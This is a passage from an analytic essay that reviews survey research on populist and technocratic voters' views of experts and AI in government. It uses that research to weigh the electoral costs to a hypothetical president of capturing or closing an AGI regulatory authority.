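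The researchers had not expected populist citizens to want so much expertise, but the result has held up. Bertsou and colleagues note that other work agrees with it, including a Spanish study, *The technocratic side of populist attitudes* (2023). Populist and technocratic citizens also share a dislike of politics, as Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti's theory would predict, but they disagree about elites. A populist voter may want a skilled engineer to run the power grid, but resent him if he claims to know what the country needs better than she does.

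Technocratic citizens are also better educated than populist ones, more interested in politics and more trusting of political institutions. They tend to avoid the political extremes. Bertsou and colleagues found that a person who placed herself at 7 on a ten-point scale from left to right had a 59 percent chance of being technocratic rather than populist, compared with 43 percent for a person at 9. Technocratic citizens were further left on economic questions than mainstream voters, although the researchers had expected them to favour free markets. A president who said he was freeing AI companies from red tape might therefore not impress these citizens.

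Bertsou thinks her results help explain why campaigns such as DOGE found support, since people who want expertise can disagree about whose. Her survey predates DOGE by four years, so this is an interpretation. But it is plausible that voters who disliked career officials accepted Elon Musk's engineers as a better kind of expert.

### Advice or command

People who say they want experts in government may want experts to make the decisions, or may only want ministers to listen to them. Ganuza and Font (2020), in *Experts in Government*, distinguished between these views in a late 2015 survey of 1,081 adults in Andalusia, southern Spain.

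Respondents first rated several ways of making decisions from 0 to 10. Elections got 8 or more from 62 percent of them, decisions by assemblies from 52 percent, letting experts take important political decisions from 46 percent, and letting those who govern decide from only 17 percent. Many people must therefore have approved of several rival arrangements at once, so a high score for experts does not necessarily show a preference for technocracy over elections.

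Ganuza and Font then made respondents choose a single role for experts. Two-thirds (66.3 percent) wanted the government to listen to experts but not let them decide. A quarter (25.6 percent) wanted experts to take part in decisions directly, and 6.3 percent would do without them.

Ten focus groups helped explain these answers. Participants complained that parties rewarded loyalty over merit, and many admired people who had studied and held a job outside politics. But they still saw elections as the source of the right to decide. Workers in insecure jobs were the most suspicious of experts, who they thought cared only about numbers: "if the numbers don't add up for the mathematician, we'll end up with nothing". Some left-wing participants pointed out that experts usually come from well-off families.

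In the survey, support for decisions by experts depended most on how capable people thought experts were. The predicted support score rose from about 3 for someone who thought experts useless to about 8 for someone who thought them highly capable. People with more trust in political institutions were also slightly more supportive of experts, which suggests respondents did not favor experts simply as a way to criticize politicians.

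An AGI authority with the final word on licences would have more power than most of these respondents wanted experts to have. A president could claim majority support for reducing it to an adviser, but only about 6 percent support for removing its scientists altogether. However, the survey covered one Spanish region more than a decade ago and asked about government in general. People may be happy for a regulator to ban a dangerous medicine without considering this rule by experts.

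### Voters for Babiš and Macron

Snegovaya (2020), in *Different Strokes for Different Folks*, used European Social Survey interviews from 2014 to 2018 to examine whether technocratic populism appeals to a particular kind of voter. If it did, a leader would know which voters he could offend by capturing an expert body. She compared people who voted for Andrej Babiš's ANO or Emmanuel Macron's party with supporters of mainstream parties in the same country. She did the same for voters of two right-wing populist parties, Marine Le Pen's in France and Tomio Okamura's in the Czech Republic.

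Le Pen's and Okamura's voters both trusted political institutions less than mainstream voters in their own countries did, and were more hostile to immigration and the European Union. Babiš's and Macron's voters had little in common. Macron's were more favourable to immigration than mainstream voters, while Babiš's were not. Babiš's voters were slightly more critical of the EU, but the difference is barely larger than chance could produce.

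Both groups trusted parties, politicians and parliament more than mainstream voters did, which is odd for supporters of leaders who attacked the political class. Both parties were in power at the time, and Snegovaya suggests that their supporters may have been pleased with institutions that had let their side win. She concludes that scholars should be cautious about treating technocratic populists as a distinct type. Guasti and Buštíková do treat them as one, but also describe the sources of technocratic populists' support as "volatile and diffuse".

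If she is right that people trust institutions more when their own party controls them, a president who captured an AGI authority might increase his supporters' trust in it. They would think honest experts had replaced biased ones, while his opponents would think the opposite. The data cannot confirm this, because each round of the survey samples different people, so it doesn't show whether any individual's trust rose after an election. The French results also come from only 644 people.

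### Letting AI decide

A leader might replace some of the authority's experts with AI, or claim that an AI system had approved his decisions. *Democracy and Technocracy in the Age of AI*, a 2026 chapter by Bertsou and other scholars, compares experts and AI as sources of authority. According to a summary by Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, both promise efficient decisions based on evidence, but AI can make decisions harder to understand and question, and can make it harder to hold anyone accountable for them. The chapter also examines how trust, fairness and human oversight affect whether citizens accept AI in public services.

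Surveys suggest that a minority would give AI real power. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites one in which 25 percent favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country, although 70 percent thought that digital change needed controlling. It also cites a 2024 study in which more than 60 percent accepted giving AI a quarter of the weight in a decision and politicians the rest. As in the Andalusian answers about experts, support was much higher for a limited role than for control.

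In an experiment in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), 1,198 respondents each judged three specific cases, about tax, welfare and bail. In some versions people did the work, and in others the government used AI. One AI version was positive, while the rest dealt with the government's dependence on the system or with how far people could assess or contest its decisions. Across all versions, 49 percent of answers favoured less AI in government, 32 percent favoured the current level and 19 percent favoured more. The 49 percent may overstate ordinary opposition, because most of the AI versions drew attention to a possible problem.

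The same respondents tended to agree that people were losing control over important government decisions, with an average of 4.9 on a seven-point scale. Populists often make this complaint about unelected officials and could easily make it about AI. A rival populist could therefore use it against a leader who relied on AI to judge AI companies. But these averages cover everyone in the experiment, and populist voters may feel differently.

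Rules seem to make people more comfortable with AI in government. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier research, describes a 2024 survey in Portugal which found that transparency and strong regulation mattered most for building trust in AI in public administration. If voters elsewhere agree, a president who wants them to accept AI in hospitals and tax offices has a reason to keep a regulator, or at least to appear to.

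### From answers to votes

Telling a survey that AI should help to govern takes less commitment than voting for it. In Tama, a suburb of Tokyo with about 150,000 people, an "AI mayor" won 4,013 votes in 2018 but only 516 in 2022, according to *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*. Interest in an AI politician evidently did not last there, though one unusual candidate is not much evidence, and some of the first votes may have been a joke or a protest.

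The surveys about experts have a similar weakness. Respondents say who should make decisions, but voters in an election choose between candidates who differ on taxes, crime and much else. Nayib Bukele's popularity rests largely on the fall in violence, for example, so a Salvadoran who dislikes his control of the AI agency might still vote for him.

Researchers can make the choice more realistic with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages that differ in several ways. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses this method to study how the public wants AI regulated. A similar experiment could describe two presidents with different policies on jobs and crime, one of whom had dismissed the head of an AI regulator. It would show how much the dismissal mattered to people who had been told about it. Real voters might not hear about it, since most probably could not name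 the head of any regulator.

The pandemic provides evidence from something closer to a real conflict between leaders and experts. According to the University of St. Gallen, technocratic citizens rated their governments more highly when those governments followed the expert consensus, and less highly in Britain and the United States, where governments departed from it. So some voters do object when a leader ignores experts. But scientists gave their advice in public, so anyone could compare it with what the government did. An AGI authority's advice might be in a secret test report, which voters could not compare with the government's actions.

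### What capture and closure would cost

These results suggest that a president would lose fewer votes by capturing an AGI authority than by closing it. Populist voters want expertise, and he could offer them his own experts. Most of the Andalusian respondents wanted experts to advise and politicians to decide, which is roughly how he would describe the captured authority. Closing the authority would please voters who saw it as part of the elite, but unless he moved its experts to a ministry, he would have to explain why nobody was checking the most advanced AI systems.

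Closure is also easier to notice than capture. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that half of all voters would object to either step if they knew about it, and that one objector in ten would change her vote. If a tenth of voters noticed that the president had replaced the authority's board, he would lose 0.5 percent of the electorate. If 60 percent heard that he had closed the authority, he would lose 3 percent. The voters he pleased would offset some of the loss. Capture would lose him more votes if the authority's scientists resigned together and explained why on television, because more voters would notice.

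Technocratic citizens are the most likely to object, but they may have no party to support. Bertsou and Caramani wrote in 2020 that no political force had yet tried to mobilise them, although Ganuza and Font describe Spain's Ciudadanos as a party that defended a larger role for experts. A technocratic voter who disliked the president's treatment of the authority might dislike the opposition's populists just as much and not vote.

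A serious AI accident could change all of this quickly. The la Caixa Foundation reports that technocratic attitudes in Spain averaged 4.7 on a seven-point scale in January 2020 and had risen by half a point by March, as Covid-19 spread. If an accident had the same effect, a president who had closed the authority would face voters who suddenly wanted it back. A president who had captured it could send its head out to reassure voters, and would be in trouble only if they learned that the head had approved the system that failed.
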